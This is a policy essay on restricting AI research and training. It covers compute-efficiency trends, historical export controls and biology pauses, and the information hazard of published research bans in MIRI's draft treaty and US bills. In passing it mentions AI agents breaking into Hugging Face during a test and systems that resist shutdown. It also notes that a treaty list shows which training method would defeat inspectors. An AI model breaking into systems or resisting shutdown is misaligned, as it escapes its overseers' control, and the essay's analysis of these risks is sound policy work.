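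People with little computing power can also invent methods. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, developed a training method called Muon in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight chips. He described it on his blog in December 2024. Two months later the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that an adapted version roughly halved the computation needed for training, and by July 2025 it had released a trillion-parameter model trained with the method. Jordan's experiment would have been far below every proposed threshold, and the idea reached China without anyone moving there. But Moonshot had to modify the method before it worked on large models, which only an organisation with many chips could have done.

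In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) sets out the conditions under which hobbyists would become a serious danger. Unsafe AGI would have to be much easier to build than safe AGI, and progress would have to depend more on software than on computing. Companies would also have to be bad at keeping their methods secret, or individuals would need much more computing than they have now. Published methods do spread quickly, as Muon did. But progress today clearly does not depend more on software than on computing, since companies would hardly spend billions on chips if they could get the same models without them.

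### How fast the computing needs fall

An unmonitored 16-chip cluster in a garage looks too small today, but the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it drops threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations at the start would take 10^25 / 3^5, or about 4 × 10^22, after five years. The cluster could perform that many in two months.

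Researchers have since published both lower and higher estimates. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), could account for a gain of 6,930 times between 2012 and 2023, which works out at about 2.2 times a year. Aaron Scher, writing on his own in December 2025, suggested in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that recent models had improved much faster, though he presented this as a quick analysis. The three rates give very different results:

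| Yearly fall | Operations needed after one year | After two years | After five years | Time on 16 H100 chips after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 4.5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^23 | more than eight months |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | two months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^16 | less than two seconds |

The highest rate can't last five years, because nobody will train a model like that in two seconds. The rate may be partly inflated because developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones and don't count the larger model's computation. But even two years at that rate would bring the training run below 10^22 operations, where MIRI's monitoring begins.

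The MIT estimate is less worrying for a second reason. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain came from switching to transformers, and that this advantage grows with model size. Small models improved far more slowly, so a hobbyist with a few chips gets less from the published methods than a company does.

All these figures concern a fixed level of ability, not the frontier. In 2019, for example, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy puts the cost of training it then at about $43,000, and in January 2026 he matched its performance in three hours for $73. By then GPT-2 was far behind the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that the largest companies had kept increasing the compute used in their training runs by a factor of four or five a year. At fourfold annual growth, a frontier run goes from 10^25 to 10^28 operations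 in the five years it takes for the compute needed to reach the old ability to fall to 4 × 10^22.

A regulator worried about a race for superintelligence can ignore hobbyists for some time, because they fall further behind companies every year. But hobbyists still matter if the worry is a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. That ability may be just as dangerous in a hobbyist's model even if companies have far better models, unless the companies have used theirs to build defences.

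A computing cap would change the comparison, because the largest legal run would stop growing. If methods improved threefold a year, then in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations would match a run of 10^24 today, the most that MIRI's draft allows. After eight years, a run that takes 10^25 operations today would need only 1.5 × 10^21, which one good gaming card might complete in six months. The cap would also slow this improvement, so it would probably hold for several years, but there is little reason to expect it to last for decades.

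### Encryption and the limits of export controls

The United States tried for decades to stop knowledge of encryption from leaving the country. It put encryption on the same export list as tanks and missiles, and companies needed a licence to sell strong products abroad. Many American companies in the 1990s therefore sold foreigners a version with short, 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by Netscape's export version in eight days, using idle computers.

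Strong encryption left the United States despite export controls, by every route that opponents of AI rules describe. Phil Zimmermann released his program PGP free in the United States in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of pages of its source code from printed books, which the government did not stop from being exported. In 1999 the American company RSA Data Security opened a subsidiary in Australia to sell encryption that Australians had written. A George Washington University survey that year counted 805 products with encryption from 35 foreign countries. The government dropped most of the controls on retail and open-source software in January 2000. By then, an appeals court had also ruled that source code was a form of speech.

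The export controls did keep strong encryption out of many ordinary products during the 1990s, which is probably what the intelligence agencies most wanted. But in 2015, after the controls had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old, weak export keys, so an attacker could force a connection to use one and then break the encryption.

An AI training method, like an encryption program, can be written down in a few pages and used anywhere. Training a frontier model is different because it requires hardware, such as 26,000 chips, that can't be exported as text in a book. The finished model is a file, however, so a thief could copy its weights without needing the data centre.

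### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists had more success. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might create a dangerous new microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as adding new antibiotic resistance to bacteria or inserting DNA from cancer-causing viruses. As far as anyone knows, university laboratories in the West complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned their recommendations into guidelines in 1976.

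Several things made compliance easy. The pause lasted less than eight months and covered a short list of experiments. Few laboratories could do them, and the people who could were among those asking for the pause, so nobody lost much ground to a rival. Most of these laboratories also depended on public grants. AI companies, by contrast, have much more money at stake and answer to investors, and MIRI wants a halt that might last decades.

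Some work did move abroad because of the later guidelines. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria, which American rules allowed only in a laboratory with the highest level of containment. The team flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, but contamination ruined the experiment. A rival group working with the company Genentech stayed in California and succeeded first. The strict rule covered only genes copied from human material, and this group had made its gene from chemicals. Regulators have at least as much reason to worry about researchers who stay and change their methods as about those who relocate.

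The failure was much worse in the Soviet Union. Around the time of Berg's letter, its government was building Biopreparat, a secret programme that used the new genetics to make weapons. In 1975 the country joined the treaty banning biological weapons, but the programme continued. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, many of which were disguised as ordinary medical research facilities. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

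### What makes research easier to restrict

These cases suggest three conditions that favour a restriction: learning the secret would save outsiders a lot of work, dangerous work is easy to recognise, and the work needs large facilities.

| | Does a secret save outsiders much work? | Is dangerous work easy to recognise? | Does it need large facilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
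| Encryption | Not for long | No | No |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | No | Yes, for a short list of experiments | No |
| Training a frontier AI model | Somewhat | Partly, by its size | Yes |
| Inventing an AI training method | Usually not for long | No | No |

Secrets can lose their value quickly. By 1974, mathematicians at a British intelligence agency had worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977 without knowing of the British work. AI methods probably spread even faster, because researchers change employers and rival companies try similar ideas at the same time. Obtaining a nuclear weapon design saves more work, because the alternative may be years of expensive tests.

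Recognising dangerous AI research is hard because the same improvement can help both a medical model and a superintelligence project. Scher and colleagues would partly address this by looking for the results of forbidden research. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence that someone had done forbidden research. They would not detect methods used only in runs too small to be inspected.

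AI training differs from encryption most clearly in needing large facilities, but Biopreparat shows that size alone is not enough to reveal banned work. Its laboratories were large and looked like legal ones, and a data centre training a forbidden model would too.

Frontier training therefore looks somewhat more like nuclear weapons than like encryption, at least while it needs thousands of chips, but research on methods looks much more like encryption. A government can expect to slow the training. If it bans the research, it can expect the work to move to other countries within a few years, unless their governments enforce the same ban.

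### Whether rivals would cooperate

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) think states have more to gain from controlling AI than they had from controlling nuclear weapons. If AI systems start designing better AI systems, a country a few months ahead could end up many generations of technology ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm its nuclear rivals safely. The countries behind would be at its mercy, and an accident could kill people everywhere. By contrast, a country can usually tolerate one more nuclear power, because its own weapons or its allies' protect it.

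Shulman and Armstrong also think an AI agreement would be harder to enforce. Inspectors would need very intrusive access to scientists and computers. A country caught breaking a nuclear treaty can be punished, but one that secretly built superintelligence might be too powerful to punish. In their model of the race, the risk depends on the number of competitors, how much luck affects who finishes first, how much speed a competitor gains by being careless, and how much each cares about building a safe system. The governments least worried about the danger would probably take the lead.

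High stakes thus give a government reasons both to sign an agreement and to cheat on it. Whether it cheats depends on whether the others would notice in time. If a secret project needed a year and inspectors usually found such projects within six months, a government would gain little by starting one. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan leaves little time. It lets countries keep their chips under supervision, so a country that threw out the inspectors could start training quickly. If countries destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the world would lose most of the AI it already uses.

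New technology might also make governments less willing to cooperate. According to LessWrong, Gubrud argued in 1997 that manufacturing with molecular machines would make countries less dependent on each other, and that AGI could hasten this. McGinnis thinks that if the United States gave up advanced AI, hostile states would have more reason to build it. His main example is the failure to persuade Iran and North Korea to give up their nuclear ambitions. But nuclear controls did limit the number of countries with the bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and there are nine today. Agreements can slow the spread of a technology even if a few countries refuse them, but that would not be enough if a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

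The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, began discussing this in 2026. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced on September 25 a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. The Chinese statement a day later used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

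The incident channel could soon be useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US government could explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an attack. The talks also make it harder to argue that China would never discuss the subject. They resemble the confidence-building stage at the start of MIRI's plan.

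Neither the American nor the Chinese government has announced a limit on training or research, or agreed to let the other inspect its data centres. An American company that slowed down would have no assurance that its Chinese rivals were doing the same.

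## How a published rule can reveal dangerous research

Suppose Congress decides that a researcher's method, training a model on practice problems that the model wrote itself, is too dangerous to study. If the law forbids only "dangerous AI research", she can't tell that it applies to her. A law that describes the method would make this clear, but someone abroad who had never thought of the method could read the law and learn what to try.

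Publishing a rule against dangerous research reveals what is dangerous, but if Congress keeps the rule secret, people won't know to obey it. This is the secrecy dilemma. Milder regulation mostly avoids it. Nobody learns a new method from a law that requires incident reports, or a licence for training runs above 10^26 operations, because everyone in the field already knows that large runs produce capable models.

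### Four premises

The argument against publishing a research ban goes like this:

1. People can obey a rule only if it is specific enough for them to know what to avoid.
2. Readers of a specific rule can see what experts think is dangerous, and therefore what may work.
3. Some of those readers will not obey.
4. Some of the people who disobey have the skill and money to act on what they have learned.

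No early work on AI regulation seems to set out the whole argument, so this version is a reconstruction. Sotala and Yampolskiy survey the early proposals for review boards and a treaty but don't ask what outsiders might learn from the experts' decisions. Critics of open-source AI came closer to the argument when they objected that openness would teach careless or malicious people how to build dangerous AI. Hibbard (2016) reports this objection in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He replied that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing, in effect denying the fourth premise.

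Even *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* (2025), a post about what could go wrong with a ban on AI development and on publishing AI research, does not mention that the rules themselves could reveal dangerous research. The three risks it discusses are that an underground laboratory might win the race, that companies might hurry to finish before the ban, and that safety research might suffer. The first two would make a revealing rule more harmful, because an underground laboratory would also read the list of forbidden methods, and a bill is public for months before anyone has to obey it. If a research ban came with the same 18-month delay as the SAFE AI Act, its readers would have that long to try the listed methods legally.

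There are legal as well as practical reasons to make rules specific. American courts strike down criminal laws so vague that ordinary people can't tell what they forbid. A rule can specify something other than the idea, such as the number of chips, but a research ban usually has to describe the research.

When regulators call a research method dangerous, readers can infer that it may work, and this inference is more reliable in AI than in most fields. People fear an AI training method mainly because it might make models much more capable, which is also why someone would want to use it. A ban on lead paint, by contrast, doesn't suggest a promising new paint.

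A published ban on AI research would probably have more readers willing to ignore it than a ban on biological weapons research. Unlike someone looking for a biological weapon, someone looking for a forbidden training method may not intend to hurt anyone. They may only want a better model, and may think the officials' fears are nonsense. They could still learn from the ban that well-informed people expect the method to work.

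### Ideas, attention and confirmation

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom calls the risk a data hazard when the danger comes from detailed information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. A research ban need not create a data hazard, since a legislature can forbid a method without publishing instructions for it.

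A ban is more likely to create an idea hazard, in which a general idea is enough to create a risk because a capable reader can work out the details. One of Bostrom's examples is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. If nobody outside the researcher's company had thought of letting a model write its own practice problems, a law against doing so would spread the idea.

More often, somebody will already have published the idea, along with thousands of others. A law can then do harm by drawing attention to it, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. A person who wants to do damage has countless ways to try and doesn't know which are best. Bostrom argues that a society's discussion of its worst weaknesses can shorten that person's search, and that the better the discussion is, the more it will help an enemy. Bostrom's 2009 draft already included the attention hazard, so the concept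 was available when people first proposed boards and treaties for AGI research.

A ban may also confirm that an idea works. Bostrom treats this as a form of idea hazard, because merely demonstrating that something is possible makes other people more likely to attempt it and succeed. But a ban is usually much weaker evidence than a demonstration, because it shows that officials were worried, and officials can worry about things that would never have worked.

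How much a ban reveals about whether a method works depends on what the officials knew. If 50 of 1,000 proposed methods work, officials who have seen companies' private results might ban 40 of those 50 and only 38 of the 950 that don't. A reader who sees a method on the banned list should then raise their estimate of its chance of working from 5% to 40 out of 78, or about half. Officials who are mostly guessing might ban 10 of the methods that work and 95 of those that don't, which would raise the estimate only to about 10%. A board that had guessed in 2012 would probably have pointed people towards projects like OpenCog and away from the neural networks that succeeded.

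So the better a government understands the research, the more its bans reveal. But Bostrom's paper lists possible harms without trying to estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of spreading information.

### What a list is worth to someone searching

An example with invented numbers shows how much an attention hazard might matter. Suppose two of 200 possible research directions are both dangerous and fruitful, and a hobbyist tries the directions one at a time in random order until reaching one of those two.

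The two good directions divide the other 198 into three groups: those he would try before the first good one, those between the two, and those after the second. The groups have an average of 66 members each, so on average he fails 66 times and succeeds on the 67th try. In general, if *k* of *N* directions are good, the average number of tries is (*N* + 1) / (*k* + 1).

Now suppose the government publishes a list of ten forbidden directions that includes both good ones. The average falls to 11/3, or about four tries. If the list has 100 directions and also includes both, the average is 101/3, or about 34.

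The savings depend on the cost of each try. The table uses $2,500, which might rent a few chips for a week. It also shows the chance of success for someone who gives up after ten tries.

| What the hobbyist knows | Average tries | Average cost | Chance of success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67 | about $168,000 | 10% |
| A list of 100 | 34 | about $84,000 | 19% |
| A list of 10 | 4 | about $9,000 | 100% |

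At one try a week, the short list cuts the search from more than a year to less than a month, at a price many enthusiasts could pay. If each try cost $1 million, the list would cut the average bill from $67 million to under $4 million. The list makes the most difference to people whose budgets fall between those two figures, because a hobbyist couldn't afford even the lower one and a large company could pay the higher one without the list.

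It also helps beginners more than experts. An expert might narrow the 200 directions to 20 herself, and would then need seven tries on average. The list of ten would save her about three tries and a beginner about 63. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar point about germs. Publishing something easy to discover does little harm if the likely misusers are a few skilled groups, because they probably know it already. But if the likely misusers are a large number of unskilled people, most of them might never discover it alone.

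In a real search, hobbyists don't choose directions at random, since they read papers and copy what companies do. They may also lack the skill to make the right direction work. If a hobbyist had only one chance in ten of succeeding even with a good direction, the short list would show him where to look, but he would probably still fail.

### Who stops and who carries on

A ban also stops people from searching, which may outweigh the help it gives to those who continue. Suppose 1,000 people each try one of the 200 directions this year. Of the 1,000 people, 950 are professionals who would obey a ban and 50 are hobbyists who would not. Without a ban, each person has a 1% chance of picking a good direction, so about ten people find one.

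If the government publishes the list of ten, the professionals avoid it and the 50 hobbyists all choose from it. Each hobbyist then has a 20% chance of finding a good direction, so about ten people succeed, the same number as without the ban, even though 95% of the field obeys it. With the list of 100, each hobbyist's chance is only 2%, and about one person succeeds.

There is a simple rule behind these results. If the list has *m* of the *N* directions and a share *f* of the searchers ignore it, the ban reduces the number of discoveries only when

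*f* < *m* / *N*

A list of forbidden research directions that covers 5% of the field backfires if more than 5% of searchers ignore the ban and use the list as a guide, while a list that covers half the field backfires only if more than half do. However, the broad list forbids 98 harmless directions, compared with eight for the short list.

The calculation overstates the danger from hobbyists in some ways. Most of them wouldn't read a statute for research ideas. If only ten of the 50 used the short list and the other 40 kept choosing at random, about 2.4 people would find a good direction, a quarter of the number who would find one without a ban. A hobbyist's discovery is also less dangerous at first than a professional's, because a professional's employer can test a new discovery on thousands of chips the following week.

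It is too optimistic about professionals. A company that secretly disobeys has both the list and the chips, and so does every laboratory in a country that has not adopted the ban. If American professionals are half the field and the rest of the world ignores the American rule, *f* is at least 50%, and even the list of 100 at best breaks even. Researchers abroad would also need to trust American experts enough to change their plans, which some might do but many would not.

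A public list also warns careful people, a benefit that the calculation leaves out. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to control mice published an experiment in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated animals. Critics feared that someone might modify smallpox the same way. Lewis and colleagues report that the Australian government thought publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. An AI researcher could likewise stumble on a method that makes models much harder to control, and a published rule might be the only warning she gets.

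Outsiders can also correct a public list. In 2013 the discoverers of what looked like a new botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it. When other laboratories obtained the bacteria, their tests indicated that an existing antitoxin did work. Withholding the sequence had slowed the work that showed the toxin was less alarming than it seemed.

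### Evidence from physics and biology

No country has banned AI research, so there are no recorded cases of people learning what to build from such a ban. The evidence comes from other fields, and most of it concerns warnings or silence rather than published rules.

Around 1940 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in the United States, led an effort to withhold results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. According to Arvin Quist's history of classification, which Mark and Scher quote, the most important paper withheld was probably a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. It indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor to sustain the chain reaction. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and chose heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

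This shows how valuable a hint can be when researchers have only a few options. If the American government had published an order against graphite research, German physicists would have had an excellent reason to repeat their measurement. However, American silence did not cause the German mistake. Quist claims only that the German programme "might have been significantly different" with the American result, and Germany also spent far less on its bomb than the United States did.

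The same silence may have helped the Soviet Union. In the usual account, the physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals early in 1942, noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin in April, and in September the government ordered uranium research to resume. Flerov was already an expert on fission, so the gap in the journals confirmed an idea he already had. His influence is hard to measure, because Soviet spies had been reporting on the British bomb project since the autumn of 1941.

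The closest example of a published rule backfiring is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Lewis and colleagues write that it showed Japan that Western powers thought biological weapons were useful, and so inspired the programme Japan used in the Second World War. The protocol named no diseases, so even a very broad rule can draw attention to a subject that few people have taken seriously before. But the idea was not new, since German agents had infected horses and mules during the First World War. Most countries that signed the protocol never built biological weapons, and the Japanese army might have pursued them anyway.

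Public warnings seem to have had a similar effect on al-Qaeda. In a 1999 memo, which a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily people could make them. The memo is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, but it is only one leader's explanation to a colleague. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had already made headlines around the world with its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, and al-Qaeda might have taken an interest without American officials' warnings. The memo supports the premise that some readers are not deterred, but it is not evidence that they can act, and al-Qaeda never produced a working biological weapon.

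When officials try to suppress a result late, it can be publicized and published anyway, as happened with two influenza papers. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between mammals. A second team, under Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had reached a similar result by a different route. An American advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days. Governments and the World Health Organization held meetings, and newspapers ran stories. In March the board reversed itself after seeing revised versions of the papers. Both were in print by the end of June, while the pause lasted about a year. From 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding some experiments of this kind.

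Lewis and colleagues argue that a public dispute over whether to release information also draws attention to it, shows malicious people which approaches experts consider dangerous, and rewards scientists who want notoriety. By 2012, newspaper readers knew which virus was involved. Nobody is known to have misused the papers, though, so the case is evidence that suppression attracts attention, but not that the attention led to harm. Lewis and colleagues recommend predicting hazards before the experiment, which would have avoided much of the publicity. But to do this on a large scale, a government has to describe in advance the experiments it is worried about.

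The United States has published such a description. Under a 2012 policy, federal agencies had to check the biology they funded or carried out for seven kinds of experiment on any of 15 germs and toxins. That makes 105 combinations, about as many as on the broad list in the example. No public evidence connects the list to an attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because biological attacks are rare, attackers seldom explain where they got their ideas, and most of the 15 were already notorious.

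### The restricted topics in Article VIII

The argument is easier to judge against a real list. MIRI's draft treaty has one in *Article VIII*, which restricts research on five topics:

1. Better methods of creating frontier models, if they improve the models' abilities or the efficiency of AI.
2. Distributed or decentralised training, and training methods suited to "widely available or consumer hardware".
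3. Approaches to AI other than machine learning.
4. Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
5. The design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international agency would classify all research on these topics as either controlled or banned. Countries would have to monitor controlled research and prevent banned research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish.

Listing the first topic in a treaty reveals almost nothing, because every frontier developer already works on it and hobbyists can learn elsewhere that better training methods produce better models. The two topics on chips aren't secret either, and hardly anyone could act on them, since a leading chip factory costs more than $10 billion.

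The topic of approaches beyond machine learning is too broad to show anyone where to search. The drafters probably included it to close a loophole, though a reader might take it as a sign that MIRI expects some other approach to work. AI methods have changed before, and according to a note to the article, even AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's 2016 Go-playing system, doesn't fit neatly into the stages of today's training.

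Training on consumer hardware is the topic on the list most useful to the people whom the treaty would find hardest to monitor. Scher and colleagues explain that their agreement restricts some research because it leads towards superintelligence, and some because it would make the agreement impossible to verify. Research on this kind of training is on the list for the second reason, so anyone who wants to escape inspection can learn from the article which technique would defeat the inspectors.

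Lewis and colleagues think information is especially hazardous when it can substitute for something a malicious person lacks. Most hobbyists lack chips, and an efficient way to train on ordinary computers would substitute for chips.

Yet hobbyists would learn little from the article that they could not already find out. Google DeepMind researchers described a way of training across poorly connected groups of chips in 2023. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished training a model with ten billion parameters on machines spread over three continents, and published the model and its code. Training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, which is above the level at which MIRI's inspectors would step in but more than 1,000 times below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The machines were professional servers, not gaming computers. Anyone interested in the subject can start from Prime Intellect's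 working code, which is much more useful than a line in a treaty.

The harder problem would begin after countries signed. *Article VIII* lets researchers ask the agency where the boundaries are, and lets the agency change them. If the researcher asked whether she may study models that write their own practice problems, and the agency published a ruling that this work is banned, the ruling would reveal far more than the original article did. Separate classes for controlled and banned work would also show roughly how the experts rank the dangers. After a few hundred rulings, five vague topics could become the short, specific list in the example.

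The agency could hardly refuse to answer, because researchers need to know whether their work is legal, especially when a mistake could send them to prison. A broad rule therefore only delays the point at which the first premise applies.

### When the argument fails

A rule reveals little if people already know that the direction it restricts is promising. An idea can be published without people knowing this, so a rule that points to it can still be valuable to them. There are thousands of published ideas, and experienced AI researchers often complain that having ideas is easy but knowing which ones work is hard. But companies reveal a great deal about which ones work through their papers, products and job advertisements. The training method Muon reached China within months without any government drawing attention to it, so a ban on Muon today would hardly help anyone identify it as promising.

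The argument also fails while money is the main obstacle, because someone who knows exactly how to train a frontier model still can't do it without thousands of chips. But this protection may not last, and people will still be able to read the old list when it ends. If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold each year, as one estimate in the previous section suggests, an experiment that costs $1 million today will cost about $4,000 in five years.

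As the example above shows, a broad rule is safer because it reveals less about which research is dangerous, provided its examples and later rulings are broad too. It is also harder to justify, because it stops more harmless work. The Geneva Protocol suggests that a broad rule is better at hiding dangerous research in a subject where thousands of people already work, such as AI training, than in one that hardly anyone has thought about.

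If the experts are wrong about which methods work, their list of banned methods can mislead people who ignore the ban. But the rule would also fail to stop the methods that do work.

The remaining case is a narrow ban on a cheap method that only a few insiders know to be promising. The researcher's method fits that description while she has just a few pages of notes, but not after she has published her paper and other people have repeated the experiment. Legislators would normally hear about the method only after that. A government could learn of it earlier if companies had to report their internal research or give inspectors access to it. Disclosure laws and embedded evaluators would make this more common, and officials would then know about methods that they could not publicly ban without revealing something about them.

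## Ways to write rules that reveal less

Officials who learn of a dangerous method can restrict it without describing it. They can limit how much computing power anyone may use, prohibit certain abilities in the finished model, or make developers follow a procedure. They can also list the methods they allow, or publish a broad category and explain its exact boundary only to researchers who ask. All these rules reveal less than a list of forbidden methods, but they either cover a lot of harmless research or miss some cheap, dangerous research.

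Suppose a university group finds a way to train language models with less computation. A partly trained model learns little from most of its examples because it already predicts them well. Other researchers have published ways to skip those examples, but identifying the examples usually takes about as much computation as skipping them saves. The group can identify them with almost no extra computation, and its models reach the usual score with a fifth of the usual total.

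Training an ordinary language model takes roughly 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the numbers the model learns) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. The group's biggest test so far, with 1 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens, took 2.4 × 10^21 operations, or about a week on eight H100 chips. The researchers want to check the method in a run ten times as large and then publish it.

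### Compute thresholds

The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) depends on a threshold. The House bill initially sets the threshold at 10^25 operations and has the new Department of Artificial Intelligence adjust it yearly, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses 10^26. Under that bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to a summary on Congress Docket.

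Someone looking for a forbidden method learns almost nothing from either number. A researcher can easily check whether she is over the limit by multiplying parameters by tokens or chips by hours. The group's larger run would take 2.4 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/400 of the House bill's threshold, so the group could do it and publish the result. A company could then use the method to reduce a run of 4 × 10^25 operations to below the threshold.

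The threshold would also apply to much less worrying work, because the pause covers fine-tuning. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, publicly downloadable since 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. A hospital that fine-tuned it for an afternoon to summarise patients' notes would apparently break the law, while the university group would not. Many developers no longer publish how much computing they used, so the hospital might not know that a downloaded model was over the limit.

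A threshold has to come down as methods improve, and the size of a reduction can reveal an advance. Suppose the department normally divides its threshold by three each year, but one year divides it by 15. Readers will guess that officials have heard of an unexpected fivefold improvement. They won't know what it is, but knowing that it exists gives them more reason to look for it. Under S. 2938, officials would also have to persuade Congress to make the change, probably with a public explanation.

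Congress could avoid this by writing a fixed schedule into the statute. If the threshold fell threefold every year regardless of what officials knew, nobody could learn anything from the cuts. But after seven years the threshold would be about 4.6 × 10^21 operations, and a great deal of ordinary university work would need approval along with the group's larger run.

### Definitions by capability

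The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence depends on what a system can do, and published accounts of the definition differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release introducing the bill on September 23, as reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

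One version bans AI systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly what most researchers mean by AGI. Some would argue that models already on sale qualify, at least for written work. The other version bans systems that exceed people in most domains, which is the usual meaning of superintelligence. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes this as the ability to "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment, which a weaker system might have if people relied on it heavily enough.

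Crowell & Moring instead describes the definition as a list of abilities, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. If any one of these were enough to meet the definition, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would already count as superintelligent.

The law firm has probably combined two parts of the bill. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports an additional restriction on some systems with dangerous abilities associated with superintelligence. Sanders and Casar say the new department would supervise the removal of abilities such as hacking and resisting shutdown. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar also told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which would explain the item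 on AI research.

None of these versions would help someone build superintelligence, because they name feared results, such as a machine that resists shutdown, without explaining how to achieve them. However, an agency enforcing the ban would need tests for each ability, and publishing a test gives other people a target to train for. The agency could keep the test questions secret, but developers would then find it harder to check their own models.

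Capability definitions are hard to obey because a developer often can't know what a model will be able to do until after training it. The bill's prison terms are for recklessness, which in criminal law usually means ignoring a risk one knows about. A careful developer who was surprised by what a model could do might therefore escape punishment, but she would still have built the model.

Under the bill, the university group could publish its discovery. Its model has 1 billion parameters and is nowhere near superintelligence. The bill also restricts systems that could help create superintelligence, but the discovery is a procedure for skipping examples, not an AI system. The law would apply only when someone used the method to build something much more capable.

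A capability definition stays useful longer than a compute threshold because it still applies when training takes less compute. The early wording about systems that someone could "easily" modify is an exception. How easy a modification is depends on the methods available, so a new paper could make a company's old model illegal even though the company had not changed it.

### Audits, reports and other duties

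The FRONTIER Act mostly sets out what companies must do about risk and lets them choose how. Its audits and assessments would depend on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess the companies. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, which would require companies to keep a way to shut down their most advanced systems.

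California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already imposes duties of this kind. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A covered developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

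Nobody could learn a training method from these laws, but the documents they require companies to publish reveal more. California lets developers black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. If a company said it had removed a passage about training to protect public safety, competitors would know it had something worth hiding.

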